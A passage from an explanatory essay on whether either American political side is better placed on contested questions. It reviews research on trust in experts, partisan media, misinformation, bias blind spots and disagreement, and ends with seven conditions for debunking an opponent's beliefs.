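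On questions with more than two possible answers, reversal alone would not produce a second cluster. If a scientist says that a patient needs 20 milligrams of a drug, two people like Charles might choose different doses. For a whole camp to agree on the same wrong dose, somebody would have to suggest it.

People sometimes react to their political opponents as Charles reacts to scientists. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, describes research by Paul Goren and colleagues, who found that Republicans supported equality of opportunity less after learning that Democrats support it. Their support fell by more than Democrats' support rose when Democrats learned the same thing. Such reactions make people anti-reliable only if their opponents are reliable, which is usually what the two sides are arguing about.

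### Whether conservatives distrust experts

Many liberals think that the American right has come to resemble Charles. They think experts are usually the best guide to climate change, vaccines and much else, and that conservatives have learned to distrust expertise itself. Joshi considers this argument and says that such distrust would make conservatives anti-reliable. But distrust alone would only stop people from using the experts' answers. To make them anti-reliable in general, it would have to lead them to reject claims because experts make them, or to trust someone else who rejects claims for that reason.

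Conservatives' confidence in science has fallen. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that the share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from nearly half in 1974 to about a third in 2010, while liberals' confidence hardly changed. In April 2020, about 85% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Only about 61% said so in late 2023. In results Pew published in January 2026, about 65% of Republicans did, compared with about 90% of Democrats.

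So most Republicans, unlike Charles, still trust scientists to some extent. Pew's question is also about scientists' motives, and someone could doubt those and still believe what scientists report about earthquakes. The Cultural Cognition Project argues that disputes over climate change and a few other subjects arise because opinions on those subjects in particular have become signs of loyalty to a group, not because the right distrusts science in general.

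Trust also depends on the type of expert. In a study described in PsyPost's *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives but expert labels still matter*, Rodrigo Reyes Cordova found that liberals trusted experts more overall, but that conservatives may respond better to experts whose research is associated with production and economic growth. Altenmuller et al. (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, found that people across the political spectrum have stereotypes about scientists' politics, such as that scientists are liberal, and that these stereotypes affect which scientists they trust. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Strange New Politics of Science*, instead describe conservative distrust of science as "collateral damage" from distrust of government.

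Trust in official experts also depends on who appoints them. Polls by the health research group KFF found that Democrats' trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for vaccine information fell sharply after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. These Democrats could say that their trust in experts hadn't changed, but that they no longer believed the agency listened to experts. Many conservatives would say something similar about universities, where they think political pressure has driven out good scholars.

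### Misled by sources they trust

In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) offers an explanation without accusing conservatives of irrationality. Levy calls a belief "bad" if it contradicts the recognised authorities on a subject even though their view, or the evidence for it, is widely available. Examples include denying evolution and human-caused climate change. Levy argues that, in central cases, people who hold bad beliefs have responded to their evidence as they should. They are like a tourist who gets lost in a foreign city after correctly reading a map that pranksters have altered.

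Levy thinks Republicans and Democrats who defer to their own leaders are doing the same reasonable thing, because those leaders seem competent and seem to share their values. The accuracy of their beliefs depends on whom they follow. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a research review, reports that conservatives find false claims more accurate when they come from conservative sources, and liberals do the same with liberal sources.

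Some evidence suggests that sources matter more than ideology. In the American part of *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, people who trusted conservative news outlets had more false beliefs about the virus. Once the researchers accounted for which outlets people trusted, conservatism no longer predicted false beliefs. This doesn't prove that the outlets caused the errors, because people may trust an outlet that tells them what they already think.

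An experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla avoids that problem. In September 2020 they paid a random selection of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week. Compared with other Fox viewers, those who switched became more likely to believe that COVID-19 can cause lasting illness and that other countries had controlled it better. Most of the effects faded after the payments stopped and people went back to Fox. The viewers had accepted unwelcome information from a source they didn't normally use, so they weren't simply believing the opposite of what CNN reported.

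Levy's account explains anti-reliability only if the trusted source itself tends to say the opposite of the truth. A business can have a reason to do that, since it has a motive to deny dangers that scientists find in its product and less need to deny dangers that don't exist. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and Oreskes and Conway argue that some of the scientists who defended tobacco later helped cast doubt on climate change. People who trusted such campaigns could have had the same opinions as Charles without meaning to reverse anybody. If the campaigns only made them unsure, however, their opinions would be closer to guesses.

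Drawing on the philosopher Alex Worsnip, Woodard objects that Levy makes it too easy for trust to be rational. If trusting someone were enough to justify deferring to them, nobody could criticise a man who trusted only people who flattered him. Worsnip thinks that people who can't tell which of two conflicting sources is better should suspend judgement. Levy does say people must stay alert to signs that a source is unreliable, and argues that they usually do.

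People find it hard to tell whether the sources they trust are reliable. Joshi has argued that laypeople can justifiably trust experts only if they see the experts answer objections, even bad ones. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that someone who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer either. Levy thinks a person can instead reason that scientists would have dealt with any good objection to the consensus on climate change by now, and that if it had changed their minds, the news would have spread. This reasoning is sound only if the experts and the media are reliable. Levy concedes that someone who uses it to dismiss good objections to bad science may not notice anything wrong.

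### Trusting one party

If reliable sources were concentrated on one side, trusting that side could make sense. Sinhababu's *In defense of partisanship* argues that one American party's media may be more accurate about policy than both the other party's media and nonpartisan news.

Each party is a coalition, and its media defend sources that suit its members and attack those that don't. Climate scientists threaten the profits of oil companies, which belong to the Republican coalition, so Republican media attack them while Democratic media respect them. Republican media respect conservative Christian leaders, while Democratic media attack them. Over time, the two parties' followers come to trust very different people, so one party's media may be right about many issues that the other's get wrong.

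Sinhababu thinks that whether Republican or Democratic media is more reliable depends on two groups in the Republican coalition, white evangelical Christians and the wealthy. If the beliefs that support each group's favoured policies are more likely to be true than the opposing beliefs, Republican media will be more reliable. If they are less likely to be true for both groups, Democratic media will be more reliable. There is roughly an even chance that the answer is the same for both groups, if the two answers are independent. If the answers differ, each party's media will be better on some issues, and trusting only one party's media would be a mistake.

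Sinhababu, a Democrat, thinks both answers favour Democrats, because the party includes so many different groups that none can fill the party's media with flattering ideas about itself without offending the others, while wealthy people can pay to promote dubious ideas that serve their interests. Sinhababu adds that nonpartisan outlets are also biased, because they want a large audience and avoid offending supporters of popular views. A Republican might reply that Christian tradition preserves moral knowledge and that employers know better than activists why firms hire. Even a varied coalition can share a mistake, for example about the cost of programmes that benefit all its members.

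Sinhababu's main example is the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Republican media supported it, and many nonpartisan outlets repeated it. In December 2002 the Democratic blogger Markos Moulitsas pointed out that if the Bush administration knew of even one weapons site, it could tell the inspectors where to look. Democratic bloggers also noted that an Iraqi drone supposedly able to attack America was made of balsa wood and duct tape and could fly no more than five miles.

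Those bloggers were right, but it is less clear that trusting the Democratic Party would have helped. Its senators voted 29 to 21 to authorise the war. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a nonpartisan newspaper chain, also questioned the evidence before the invasion. A Republican could choose a different example, such as inflation after the Democrats' $1.9 trillion stimulus of March 2021. Many Democrats expected inflation to be mild and brief, but it reached 9.1% in June 2022, partly because of supply shortages and the war in Ukraine. Sinhababu accepts that no single example can settle which party's media are more reliable.

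Woodard doubts that deferring to one's own party works well, even by the standards of those who do it. People often get their values from the party, and many defer to it out of loyalty, like a child who believes everything his parents say because he wants them to love him. Even if the parents are always right, wanting their love isn't a rational basis for believing them.

Woodard also cites evidence that party cues lead people away from their own values. Howard Lavine and colleagues asked people to choose between two policies, one of which was closer to their stated values. When committed partisans learned that their party supported the other policy, their chance of choosing the closer one fell by more than 30 percentage points. People with mixed feelings about their party did not show this effect.

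People whose choices don't match their values aren't necessarily making a mistake. A voter who wants to help tenants might stop supporting rent control on learning that the party opposes it, and the party might know more about how landlords would respond. But if the voter would have followed the party whichever side it took, the voter's opinion is only as reliable as the party's. Woodard recommends having fewer and weaker opinions. People could study one or two issues closely and suspend judgement on others, or choose a less extreme position, such as a minimum wage of $12 instead of $15.

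### Telling true news from false

R. Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond (2021) also tested the two sides' accuracy directly, by surveying 1,204 Americans every two weeks for six months in 2019. Each time, participants judged 20 political claims that had recently drawn a lot of attention on social media, half of them true and half false. Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling the true claims from the false ones.

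Garrett and Bond also had people rate whether each claim was good for liberals or conservatives. The results were lopsided.

| | Good for liberals | Good for conservatives | Good for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| False claims | 23% | 46% | 31% |

These proportions could produce a gap on their own. Suppose everybody correctly judges 70% of neutral claims, 80% of claims where the right answer suits their side, and 60% where it doesn't. Liberals would then judge 74% of all the claims correctly and conservatives 66%, even though both groups were equally biased. If a liberal and a conservative disagreed about a claim, the conservative would be right only about 41% of the time. If equal numbers of claims favoured each side, both groups would judge 70% correctly.

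Garrett and Bond found that the mix of claims explained part of the real gap, though conservatives still did slightly worse after the researchers accounted for it. So conservatives' greater inaccuracy in 2019 depended partly on which stories were circulating, and it could shrink or reverse if liberals' favourite stories became less accurate.

Mubashir Sultan and colleagues (2024) combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged news headlines. Participants correctly judged 69% of the true headlines and 67% of the false ones. Democrats told true from false better than Republicans did, though both groups did better than chance. People were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics. Showing where a headline came from improved people's judgements, and it helped Republicans more than Democrats. If Republicans had been treating a respectable source as a sign that a headline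 was false, seeing the source should have made their judgements worse.

Some wrong answers in such studies may not be sincere. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and Donald Trump's, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump voters picked Trump's, although the other crowd was obviously much larger. Levy interprets their answers as a way of cheering for their side. In other experiments, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties on factual questions. The unpaid answers may therefore have been insincere, although Levy notes that people who were paid might instead have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

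Other poll respondents are joking. Levy and colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier research and one they had made up, about a Canadian army of giant, superintelligent raccoons. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among everyone else. More than half of those who endorsed it agreed both that the coronavirus didn't exist and that 5G phone networks were spreading it. Counting such answers as beliefs exaggerates how many people hold strange ones, and also exaggerates the difference between the parties if one party has more jokers.

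### Who shares false news

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) used records of what people post, which don't depend on survey answers, to study 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Trump's supporters shared far more links to low-quality news sites than Joe Biden's did. Conservatives often object that fact-checkers lean left, so the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites. The difference remained even when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings. They found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

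A link to an unreliable site can still lead to a true story. Thomas Renault, Mosleh and David Rand (2025) therefore looked at individual posts on X, where users can write corrections called Community Notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many notes marking them as misleading as posts by Democrats, although Republicans weren't much overrepresented among X's users.

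This makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to biased raters. But raters only judge posts that somebody chose to write a note about. If note-writers look harder for mistakes by Republicans, they will find more of those mistakes. A false post is also more likely to attract a note if it comes from a widely read politician than if it comes from an unknown person.

Sahar Baribi-Bartov, Briony Swire-Thompson and Nir Grinberg (2024) matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 2,107 of those people, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites. Republicans were overrepresented among the 2,107, but the behaviour of so few people is poor evidence about the millions of Republicans who never share such links. It may be better evidence of which false stories other Republicans are likely to see.

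### Choosing the questions and the experts

Studies of popular news stories partly answer the objection that researchers choose questions to embarrass conservatives, because researchers use the stories that get the most public attention. Researchers who test whether people agree with experts have more freedom to choose their questions, and some questions could favour conservatives. Joshi points out that self-described liberals are more likely than conservatives to take astrology seriously. Conservatives are also closer to economists on some questions, although Caplan found no general advantage for them. In a 2014 Pew survey, 65% of the scientists in a large American scientific society favoured building more nuclear power plants, compared with 45% of the public. Republicans have long supported nuclear power more than Democrats have.

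Conservatives might therefore score higher than liberals on a test about nuclear power and price controls, but lower on one about climate change and tariffs. This selectiveness is hard to reconcile with a general habit of believing the opposite of what experts say. It fits better with each side listening to experts whose conclusions suit it.

Conservatives may also have good reasons to trust some fields less. José Duarte and colleagues (2015) argue that American social psychology has lost nearly all its conservatives and that this has harmed its research. For example, one study measured the "denial of environmental realities" partly by whether people rejected the statement that an environmental catastrophe would soon happen if things continued on their present course. Someone who rejected that statement might have been disagreeing with a forecast rather than denying a known fact. They think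 researchers would have noticed such problems if more of their colleagues had been conservative.

Diego Reinero and colleagues (2020) tested whether the political slant of psychology papers is related to how well their findings replicate. They had people from across the political spectrum rate the slant of 194 papers whose results other researchers had tried to reproduce. Papers with a liberal slant were no less likely to replicate than papers with a conservative one. This is reassuring about the results, but it doesn't address the complaint about how researchers describe them, because a questionnaire can give the same result every time even if researchers mislabel what it measures.

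A field's political leaning is a reason to give its findings less weight, but not to believe the opposite. For example, a field might always give either a liberal or a conservative answer, and its researchers might find the liberal answer 90% of the time when it is correct but the conservative answer only 50% of the time when that is correct. Someone who initially thinks the two answers equally likely should then consider a liberal finding 64% likely to be right and a conservative finding 83% likely. The liberal finding is still evidence for the liberal answer, but a conservative finding is stronger evidence for the conservative answer because the researchers' bias makes that finding less likely.

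Experts can also lose trust by presenting political judgements as part of their expertise. In June 2020 more than a thousand American health professionals signed a letter that supported protests against racism during the pandemic but opposed protests against stay-at-home orders. Their expertise covered how the virus spreads in crowds, but whether one cause justified the risk and the other didn't was a question about values. A conservative could reject their answer and still believe what they said about infection.

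### From news to policy

Even if one side is better at spotting false news, it may not be better at judging policy. A senator's vote on a bill is a matter of record, so someone who follows the news closely could easily know it and still have no special insight into whether the bill was a good idea. That judgment depends on what the bill will do, which may be uncertain, and on how much weight to give to the people it helps and harms.

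Factual beliefs seem to have little influence on some policy opinions. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin found that telling people the true figure made their estimates more accurate but hardly changed their views on immigration. Those views evidently didn't depend much on the mistaken figure, so the mistake doesn't discredit them.

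Errors matter more when an opinion about a policy depends directly on the mistaken claim. If a voter opposes a vaccine programme only because they believe the vaccine causes autism, evidence that the belief is false removes their reason for opposing it. The same voter's opposition to abortion might not depend on any false news story. A debunker who argues that one side's worse record on news makes it wrong on contested questions would have to show that its opinions on each question depend on its errors.

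## What must be shown to say that one side is better placed

One side is better placed if it is more likely than the other to be right on the contested questions. Showing this requires a comparison, so a debunker who traced all of the other side's opinions to errors would still need to explain how their own side formed its opinions.

People who call their opponents biased tend to assume that their own side is better placed. Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, who both taught philosophy at Harvard, talked about politics at length and never settled their disagreement. Putnam thought a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick, a libertarian, from seeing certain things. Nozick could have said the same about Putnam. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks what would count as a good reason for calling someone biased. Ballantyne defines a bias as a disposition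 to form opinions on some matter in a way that risks systematic error. Someone with such a disposition can still be right, and unbiased people make mistakes too, so showing that an opponent is wrong doesn't establish bias.

### Four ways to call an opponent biased

Ballantyne rejects the crudest argument that one side is better placed, which starts by assuming that your own answer is right. Suppose you think the minimum wage should rise and your opponent doesn't. You infer that your opponent is mistaken and, since your opponent is intelligent and has read the same studies, that the mistake is due to bias. Ballantyne's objection is that this reasoning would work against anybody. For example, a first-year student could use it to dismiss every economist who disagreed.

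A better way to show that one side is better placed is to point to evidence that leaves only one reasonable answer. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen calls members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen the photographs from space "intellectually perverse". Ballantyne accepts this kind of argument when the evidence is that strong, but thinks that in most of the disagreements we care about it isn't. Evidence that strong also makes the charge of bias unnecessary.

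You can also look for something known to bias people. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, imagines going to a contest for high-school musicians. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can safely discount his opinion, because you knew before the contest that parents tend to overrate their children.

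Ballantyne adds that being a parent is not enough reason to discount the father if he is a professional judge of such contests, with training that helps him avoid favouritism. Before calling someone biased, you should therefore look for anything that might counteract the bias, and people seldom do this for their opponents. They also tend to explain other people's behaviour by character when circumstances would explain it better. If a cyclist crashes, we assume he is reckless, when he may just have been late for an appointment. Whatever biases your opponent may also bias you. If you are Kirsten's aunt, for example, family ties may bias you just as they may bias Aksel's father.

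The philosopher Richard Fumerton relies on self-knowledge instead. Fumerton claims to have more of it than a great many other academics, and therefore a more neutral perspective on philosophy and politics. Fumerton reasons that if someone in a dispute must be biased and it isn't Fumerton, it must be the other person. Fumerton admits that this risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk". Many people reason the same way without admitting it, and experiments suggest that they shouldn't trust their belief that they are unbiased.

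### Why bias is easier to see in other people

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students as "tendencies" or "effects". One was the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

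Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students still rated themselves as less biased, though the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). Travellers at San Francisco's airport also thought they were less biased than other travellers there. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read an explanation of how the tendency to rate oneself too favourably could have affected their answers, and they insisted that their ratings were accurate.

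Vanity doesn't fully explain the results, because the students in the second survey admitted to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long tasks take. They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these (5.68 against 5.05), though the difference could be due to chance. People notice these failings, at least afterwards, because the deadline passes or their hands shake, but a biased judgement feels like any other judgement.

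Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, explains that people look into their own minds for signs of bias and find none, because bias mostly works unconsciously. They judge other people by their behaviour. Ballantyne compares this to the lack of oxygen that impairs pilots. The physiologist J. S. Haldane, who studied it by having himself shut in a low-pressure chamber, wrote that he was always confident of his sanity at the time and realised only afterwards that he couldn't have been sane. Trying harder to avoid bias may not help. A common technique is to argue against your own first judgement, but some psychologists report that the more people try this, the more they may convince themselves they were right all along.

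Disagreement also makes other people look biased. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more of the American president's decision to self-interest than students who supported the invasion did. In the 2022 book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that judgements like these needn't be irrational. A bias is a systematic departure from some standard, such as the truth, so who looks biased to you depends on what you think is true. Suppose a newspaper reports that a policy cut crime by 5%. A reader convinced that it cut crime by 10% will think the paper is slanted against the policy, while a reader convinced that it did nothing will think the paper is slanted in favour.

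The same goes for accusations of bias. A liberal who thinks liberals are right about policing has to conclude that anyone who calls them biased about it is mistaken. An accuser who only ever says this about liberals will look biased too. Reasonable people on both sides can therefore make the charge sincerely. But if you would see bias in your opponents whichever side was right, seeing it is no evidence that they are worse placed than you.

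### Reasons that don't depend on your own answer

You need an independent reason to trust or distrust a side, meaning one that doesn't rest on your own answers to the contested questions. Christensen gives the example of a restaurant bill. You and a friend often split the bill in your heads, and when you have disagreed, checking with a calculator has shown each of you to be right equally often. Tonight you calculate $43 each and your friend calculates $45. You can't use your answer of $43 as a reason to think your friend made the mistake, because the disagreement calls that answer into question. By contrast, what you know about parents and their children doesn't depend on who played better in the contest.

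Kelly objects that this demand gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose two equally good judges study evidence that makes some claim 20% likely. One says 20% and the other says 80%. If each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own, both end up at 50%, although only one reasoned well. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that their positions still differ, because the judge who reasoned well has reacted properly to a colleague's opinion that happened to be misleading, while the other has yet to correct a mistake. Partisans who have read the evidence correctly are like the first judge. Their reasoning is better, but they can't use it to show that their opponents are biased.

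In politics, either side can easily find independent reasons to think the other less reliable. Christensen imagines that economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage helps the poor. A liberal might say that economists tend to be well off, so self-interest biases some of them towards conservative conclusions. A conservative might say that universities prefer to hire liberals, which biases the profession the other way. Neither argument assumes anything about the minimum wage. But people readily accept reasoning that supports what they already believe, and discrediting an opponent does that indirectly. Christensen concludes that we probably overrate such arguments and should often be more generous to our opponents than we feel inclined to be.

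Some disagreements involve so many related questions that setting aside everything in dispute leaves hardly anything by which to judge the two sides. The philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants and how important rights are in ethics. Elga thinks that if Ann sets aside her beliefs about all these matters, there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be on abortion. She therefore has no reason to regard Beth as her equal, and needn't become less confident because Beth disagrees.

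Christensen is less sure, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to compromise shrinks gradually as the disagreement widens, because fewer grounds remain for respecting the other person. For the same reason, Christensen doesn't have to compromise with someone who rejects evolution on the authority of scripture. They disagree about the scientific method itself, so he lacks strong neutral grounds for thinking this person is likely to be right.

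This defence lets Ann stay confident, but it doesn't show that she is better placed than Beth, because Beth can use it too. It also works only for closely related issues. If carbon taxes are unrelated to abortion, Beth's views on the soul give Ann no reason to distrust her about carbon taxes.

### When repeated disagreement is evidence

The number of disagreements between two sides does not by itself show which side is less reliable. Partisans sometimes argue as if it did, saying that the other side must be hopeless because it is wrong about guns, wages, policing and the climate. In Elga's example, you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If nobody ever tells you the results, you can't conclude that your friend is the worse judge, however many times you disagree.

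Repeated disagreements can reveal that another source is bad if you already know that your own is good. Christensen asks us to imagine that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of facts, while the other 1% are right about only 1% of facts. You know that yours is a good one. You look up the answer to a yes/no question, and a stranger's almanac disagrees. The probability that yours is right is only about 60%, because good almanacs sometimes make mistakes and bad ones are rare. But if the two disagree three times in a row, the stranger's is more than 99% likely to be a bad one, and you can go back to trusting yours about all three answers.

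Partisans can't reason this way. They have no publisher to vouch for their opinions. They also compare answers only on questions that already divide them, whereas you looked up your facts at random. If liberals and conservatives drew political questions at random, they would keep finding that they agreed, about slavery for example.

### Whether irrationality can be one-sided

Even if both sides reason in the same way, one may end up with more false beliefs. In *Asymmetrical Irrationality*, McKenna imagines Catriona, a conservative who thinks crime is rising, and Laurie, a liberal who thinks it is falling. Each has listened to people who share their politics. They can't both be right, but it is hard to say that one was less rational than the other.

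McKenna points out two gaps in the usual argument that neither side is less rational than the other, without taking a position on whether one is. First, two sides can share a bias but have different amounts of it. Second, "rational" has more than one meaning. In one sense, you are rational if you form your beliefs well given everything you can tell from the inside, and Catriona and Laurie may both be rational in this sense. In another, you are rational only if your way of forming beliefs generally leads to the truth, and perhaps only one of them meets that standard.

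The second sense can be uncomfortable for the side with the true beliefs. McKenna thinks it plausible that a typical liberal would believe in climate change even if it were a myth, much as Susan's cousin Mark might. Liberals would still be better placed on that issue, because being better placed depends on accuracy, but they couldn't cite superior rationality as proof.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that such comparisons are useful in ordinary arguments, because people can always invent another bias. In *Caution On Bias Arguments*, on Slate Star Codex, he points out that a critic could accuse him of conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of liberal bias because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. A critic could likewise say that supporters of colonising the moon have seen too many science fiction films, or that opponents have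 an inborn preference for forests and grasslands.

It is also unclear whether a personal stake makes someone's opinion worse. In a debate about teachers' pay, a teacher has more to gain than a plumber but also knows more about teaching. When Edward I of England was considering whether to expel the Jews, they had far more at stake than he did, and it would have been a terrible idea to discount their opinions for that reason. People can call the affected party biased or well informed depending on whether it agrees with them.

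Alexander accepts that it can be worth mentioning a bias if the listener doesn't know about it, if somebody has measured it, or if there is an unbiased source to turn to instead. For example, you might distrust a drug trial that the manufacturer paid for and look for one by an independent laboratory. Unbiased sources are much harder to find in politics.

### What debunking an opponent changes

Suppose two judges, A and B, answer a yes/no question, and you start out thinking the two answers equally likely. A says "yes" and B says "no", and their errors are independent. If each is right 60% of the time, A's answer multiplies the odds on "yes" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and B's answer divides them by 1.5, so the probability of "yes" stays at 0.5. The table shows what happens when you learn something new about the judges.

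| How often A is right | How often B is right | Odds on A's answer | Probability of A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.5 × 0.67 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.50 |

Finding out that B only guesses raises your confidence in A's answer to 0.6, the same as if B had said nothing. It removes an objection to A's answer without adding any support. Your confidence would rise to 0.69 only if you found out that B is right just 40% of the time, which would make B's "no" a reason to say "yes". If you found out that A and B were both guessing, your confidence would return to 0.5.

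Suppose you are A. You have good evidence that B guesses, and you naturally assume that you don't. But suppose a neutral observer would think it equally likely that you are right 60% of the time or that you are guessing too. Then you should expect to be right 55% of the time, and your confidence should be no higher than 55%.

Debunking can also change which side is more likely to be right without making anyone less reliable. Suppose three people say "yes" and five say "no", all of them independent and right 60% of the time. The probability that "no" is correct is then 0.69. If you discover that the five all copied the same newspaper columnist, who is also right 60% of the time, their answers count as one. "Yes" now leads by three to one, and the probability that it is correct is 0.69.

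### Seven conditions

A debunker has to show seven things before concluding from a psychological explanation that one side is better placed. Suppose Aksel's whole family came to the contest and they all prefer his performance to Kirsten's.

1. **The cause really operates on the contested beliefs.** The relatives prefer Aksel because they are proud of him, and didn't simply hear him play well.
2. **It is truth-insensitive in that domain today.** They would have preferred him however he played.
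3. **It is stronger on one side.** You aren't related to Kirsten.
4. **It pushes that side's members the same way.** Pride makes all the relatives favour Aksel, so they make the same mistake together.
5. **The other side has no matching bias there.** You didn't prefer Kirsten because she happened to play your favourite piece.
6. **The other side's own reliability has independent support.** At past contests, your opinions usually agreed with those of professional judges.
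7. **The explanation covers as many issues as the verdict does.** Family pride discredits what the relatives say about Aksel, but not what they say about who should come third.

The first two conditions are enough to show that one side is unreliable. If pride produced the relatives' opinion and would have produced it however Aksel played, their opinion is no evidence of who played better. But if you picked Kirsten by tossing a coin, you aren't better placed than they are.

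A debunker can show that a side is anti-reliable in two ways. The first is to find a cause that leads people away from the truth, like Charles's habit of believing the opposite of whatever scientists say, but such causes are rare. The second is to show that one side's opinions on the contested questions are no better than guesses while the other side's are better than chance, so that the other side is right in most of their disagreements. The second way also requires meeting the remaining conditions, because the other side may be guessing too if it shares the cause or has another bias with the same effect, and nobody can tell whether it is without independent support for its reliability.

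People probably accept the condition about direction too easily. Traldi describes research showing that we see less variety in other groups than in our own, and notes that this makes it more tempting to explain all of a group's beliefs by a single cause. Someone who paid attention to disagreements within the opposing side would need several explanations, and some of them might not discredit the beliefs they explain.

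The condition about coverage greatly affects the size of the advantage. Suppose an explanation shows that one side is guessing on three of Joshi's nine contested issues. The other side is right 60% of the time on those three, and the two sides are equally reliable on the other six. The other side should then expect to be right in about 53% of disagreements overall (60% on three issues and 50% on six), which is too small an advantage to support much partisan confidence.

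### Comparing the six explanations

The table applies the seven conditions to the six main explanations. The entries are rough judgements of evidence that comes mostly from the United States.

| Condition | Party alliances | Sensitivity to threat | Loyalty, authority and sanctity | Small-group instincts about the economy | Biased reasoning from group loyalty | Distrust of experts and choice of sources |
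|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual target | Both sides | Right | Right | Left | Both sides | Right |
| Operates on the contested beliefs | Partly | Weak evidence | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Truth-insensitive there today | Largely | Not shown | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Depends on the source |
| Stronger on one side | No | Depends on the threat | Yes, moderately | No | Not overall | Probably |
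| Pushes members the same way | Yes | On a given danger | Yes | Not always | Yes | When they share sources |
| Other side free of matching bias | No | Not shown | Not shown | No | No | Varies by subject |
| Other side's reliability has independent support | No | No | No | No | No | On news, to some extent |
| Covers as many issues as the verdict | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Not shown |

None of the six explanations meets all the conditions. Party alliances and group loyalty could affect beliefs on nearly every contested question, but they affect both sides. Sensitivity to threat, the moral foundations and economic instincts are each relevant to only some of the questions. Of these three, researchers have clearly found a difference between the two sides only for the moral foundations. It is hard to show that the moral foundations meet the second condition, because whether a feeling of sanctity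 is insensitive to the truth depends on whether anything really is sacred, and the two sides disagree about that.

Distrust of experts comes closest to showing that one side is better placed. Conservatives have done worse than liberals at telling true news from false, so a liberal has some independent support for claiming to be better placed on that sort of factual question. The advantage needn't extend to policy or values, and it may not hold on particular factual subjects. McKenna reports Dan Kahan's finding that conservatives tend to underestimate the risks of global warming and liberals tend to overestimate those of nuclear power.

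A partisan is more likely to meet the conditions by taking one issue at a time. A liberal can support the claim that humans are warming the planet by citing scientists whose methods also work on subjects that no party cares about. A supporter of free markets can cite economists from both parties, and the figures from San Francisco, to show that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. But a partisan who has such evidence doesn't need the psychological explanation.

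### Keeping score

Independent support for a side's own reliability is the condition that the six explanations meet least often. People who split a restaurant bill can easily check their answer with a calculator. The nearest equivalent to that check in politics is a record of predictions made before anyone knew the answer.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such predictions about elections, wars, economic growth and other subjects from 284 experts over about two decades. Whether an expert was on the left or the right made little difference to their accuracy. How they thought mattered more, and those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

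McKenna describes a study by Kahan and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. People who enjoy learning about science for its own sake judged risks such as global warming more accurately, whatever their politics, and were more willing to read things that contradicted their views. This is only one study, but it suggests that the people who are better placed on some questions may belong to both sides.

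Experts may differ from ordinary partisans, and Tetlock's questions weren't chosen to separate the two parties. In a direct test, each side would write half the questions, and both sides would answer all of them before the outcomes were known. They might predict how many jobs a state will lose after raising its minimum wage, or how many crimes defendants will commit after a court stops requiring bail. If one side were consistently more accurate, including on the questions its opponents had written, it would have an independent reason to call itself better placed on predictions of that kind. It would still have to argue separately about how many lost jobs a higher wage is worth.
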